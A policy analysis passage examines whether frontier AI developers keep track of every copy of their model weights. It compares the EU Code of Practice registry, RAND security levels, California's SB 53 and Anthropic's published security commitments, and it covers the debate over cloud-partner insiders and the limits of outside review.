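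The company must also control access to each device that stores weights, and set up alerts for when weights are copied to devices it does not manage. It must encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and may decrypt them only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. At least every six months, it must review which people and programs are authorised to access the weights, which should catch permissions that are no longer needed.

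The Code omits some of RAND's SL3 controls. It doesn't cap the number of copies or specify who must approve a new one, and the alert wouldn't go off if a researcher copied a checkpoint from one company server to another. That copy belongs in the registry, but Samwald and colleagues don't explain how a company should find unreported copies, which is the purpose of the searches in RAND's SL2 benchmark. The Code also has no separate item for wrong settings. To find them, it relies mainly on red-teaming, in which friendly attackers test the defences.

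The duty to protect a model lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it continues after the model is retired. A large exception covers any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is mostly reasonable, because a thief would usually do better to download the open model, but an older private model could still be better at some particular dangerous task. A company's obligations also shrink whenever a stronger open model appears, and its oldest models, whose copies are the most likely to be forgotten, tend to become exempt first.

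Companies may replace the registry with another measure that achieves the same aim, and may phase in the measures as their models become more capable. They must justify any substitute in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report must also explain how far the company's security matches relevant guidance. The Code gives RAND's 2024 report as an example of such guidance.

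The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the registry. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

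These powers enforce the Act, and the Code is only one way to show compliance with it. A company without a registry would not automatically be breaking the law, but it would have to show in some other way that its security was adequate. Signing the Code does not prove compliance either, since its opening pages state that even following it is not conclusive evidence.

### California's disclosure law

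California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must describe their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't prescribe specific practices, so a company can comply without mentioning copies of the weights. The company can also redact details that would endanger its security.

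A developer that breaks the commitments in its framework faces financial penalties, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. This gives companies a reason to write vague commitments. A company that promised to search its network for stray copies every month would be liable if it missed a month, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to use "appropriate controls".

Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists unauthorised access to weights, and their removal, as such incidents. But the law as passed counts these only if they result in death or bodily injury, so this provision would probably not require a company to report the theft of a checkpoint from a forgotten server.

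Anthropic says in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that its framework covers how it protects model weights. The company plans to use the same framework for other regulations and to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice.

### What companies promise

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, compares the policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and lists the security of model weights as an element they share. The International AI Safety Report 2026 notes that the commitments vary. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, for example, recommended protection "generally aligned" with particular RAND levels. A developer could follow that wording and still skip individual measures, such as the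 search for stray copies.

Anthropic has published enough about its security to compare it with RAND's measures one by one. The table compares two of its documents with the EU Code. The first is a set of October 2024 plans for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of protections that Anthropic brought into force in May 2025. The second is the July 2026 version of its current policy.

| Measure | EU Code | Anthropic's ASL-3 plans, 2024 | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 |
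|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of weight copies | Registry of all devices and locations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Restricted storage locations | No limit on locations, but alerts for copying to unmanaged devices | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Approval for copying | No approver named | Approval for access to weights, with no separate rule for copying | Not mentioned |
| Configuration monitoring | No separate item | Regular audits of cloud environments | Not mentioned |

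Anthropic's 2024 plans are strongest on misconfiguration. The company still has them on its policy page and calls them non-binding (Anthropic, 2026). It said it would audit its cloud environments regularly and fix any gaps promptly. Engineers would have to define all new production infrastructure in code, and the security team would review changes. Defining infrastructure in code makes a wrong setting easier to spot because reviewers can read it. But the rule covers production systems, and a researcher's leftover copy is more likely to be somewhere else.

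Anthropic also planned to end standing access to the weights. Employees would need a justification, a colleague's approval and a hardware key to get access for a limited time. That should reduce the number of new stray copies, since fewer people could make one, though an approved employee might still leave a copy behind when their access expired. The plans also include a detailed inventory of software components, rather than copies of the weights, and fake model weights as a trap for intruders, as RAND suggests.

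Anthropic named two-party authorisation and limits on outgoing bandwidth among its security measures when it brought ASL-3 into force. A bandwidth limit can partly make up for a missing inventory of copies, because a limit on the whole company network slows the theft of any copy there, including one nobody knows about. It doesn't help with a copy in a separate cloud account or on a partner's server.

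None of the four measures appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, but the specifics may change. It also recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's SL4 once models become capable enough, but says it can't promise to do this alone. According to an appendix, Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models and now prefers to say what a developer should be able to argue about its risks.

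So the absence of a copy registry from this policy is poor evidence that Anthropic doesn't have one. The company has signed the EU Code, which calls for a registry or an equivalent, and it handles regulatory requirements in separate documents. But outsiders can't use the voluntary policy to hold Anthropic to a registry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, takes a mixed view of the February 2026 rewrite that introduced this approach. GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

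Anthropic (2026) sets more specific goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. By January 2027, it aims to have centralised records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for security threats. If these records include the copying of weights, they could largely serve as a registry of copies made from then on. By July 2027, it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements, reasoning that security depends on the weakest link. The public version of the roadmap doesn't include the list.

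In the roadmap, Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it was sceptical about the feasibility of isolated networks within the next one to two years. But the isolated network RAND suggests at SL3 would serve only a few researchers, which would be a much smaller undertaking than moving a whole company onto one.

### Claude in other companies' data centres

Some of the copies a registry records are in data centres that belong to other companies. Anthropic serves Claude from data centres owned by Amazon, Google and, under a partnership announced in November 2025, Microsoft. That month Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that this arrangement probably broke Anthropic's security commitment.

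Anthropic's policy at the time promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. Habryka objected that it made no exception for Anthropic's own hosts, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could have such teams too. With a senior executive's backing, a team could get practically unlimited physical access to the machines that run Claude, and Habryka believed a competent one could then extract the weights. Habryka thought an attempt unlikely, putting the chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent.

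Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections covered every environment where the company deployed its models, including the cloud, but declined to discuss particular partnerships. But Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said the policy did not cover this threat. In May 2025 Anthropic had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop, and Karnofsky counted people at a cloud partner with authorised access as insiders.

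Habryka objected that nearly everyone would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The policy defined sophisticated insiders as those who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. Habryka estimated that if this included data-centre staff, the policy would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, where readers would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky said the term was meant to convey authorised access to the weights, and doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had it. Karnofsky was unsure why the policy was worded more broadly, and offered to press for a clearer version.

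This concession weakened the argument based on the exclusion. An executive who can send a team to a server but is not authorised to read the weights on it is not a sophisticated insider under Karnofsky's narrower definition. Anthropic would therefore have to rely on Clinton's claim that the protections also work in the cloud.

The two sides also disagreed on the technical question of whether they do. A defender of the cloud companies cited Amazon's Nitro system, which gives Amazon's staff no means of reading customers' data, and a review in which the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that design. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have often defeated such protections. Anthropic had published a paper on what would be required for confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep data unreadable even to the owner of the machine. Habryka thought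 most data centres did not yet meet most of those requirements. The EU Code calls for confidential computing "as appropriate", which leaves developers to decide how much of it to use.

Later versions of the policy don't settle who counts as an insider, and version 3.4 uses the word without defining it. Its changelog records the reasons for the 2025 exclusion. Anthropic was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and thought a jailbreak (a trick that gets round the model's refusals) was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought too few employees were capable of stealing the weights to affect the risk much. The new policy adds that under a credible industry-wide safety regime, which does not yet exist, companies subject to it would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights.

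RAND's SL3, by contrast, covers insiders. A rented machine could meet SL3's rule against sharing hardware with less secure uses if no other customer's programs ran on it. The limit of 20 people who can make copies is harder to meet, because a cloud technician who could extract the weights from a machine would presumably count towards it.

Anthropic knows where it deploys Claude, so the copies in these data centres are tracked. But like any limit on access, a policy that treats people differently based on their access to "systems that process model weights" depends on knowing where all the copies are.

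### What outsiders have checked

RAND has come closest to a general statement about current practice. In their July 2026 report on research know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the measures at their lower security levels match practices that "most frontier AI developers might already be implementing". The statement is about know-how, but it has some bearing on untracked copies of weights because each of the report's security levels builds on the corresponding level for weights.

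The "might" matters because the researchers did not inspect any company. They asked 20 workshop participants, half of whom contributed by worksheet, and eight expert interviewees to judge how feasible various attacks were and how well defences would work. In the final chapter, they say it seems likely that many developers have either adopted the basic measures or should be interested in doing so, which would be true even if few had adopted them.

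The same experts rated misconfiguration as feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs, because it depends on failures by the defender's people and processes. They were rating attacks on research know-how, so their ratings don't show that AI companies' weight stores are badly configured, but the ratings are still a reason not to take the "might" as reassurance.

Some of the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add to protect know-how would also help with stray copies of weights. Their second level includes structured exit procedures for departing employees and rules for disposing of old hardware. An exit interview is a good time to ask researchers which servers still hold their experiments. The third level adds tags that the system uses to restrict where sensitive files can go, so protection depends less on people remembering what is in a folder.

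Anthropic has arranged some outside review of its conduct, but little of it would find model weights left on a forgotten server. About once a year, it commissions a third party to assess whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, and it says this review will not cover substantive outcomes. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its security measures, with some redactions. It must get an outside review of the report only if a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are significant, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. Anthropic chooses these reviewers for their experience in testing models for dangerous capabilities. Auditing a storage network takes different skills, and a reviewer who reads a report learns only about the copies that the company knows about.

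The AI Office is better placed than any other outsider to check how companies track and store their model weights. Signatories to the Code must give it their security reports, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions, along with any available reports from independent security reviews. The public will see much less, because the Code asks companies to publish summaries only where necessary. Since August the Commission has also been able to request further information, so it could ask a developer for its registry and for evidence of how it searches for unregistered copies. The Commission does not appear to have published any findings on the subject.
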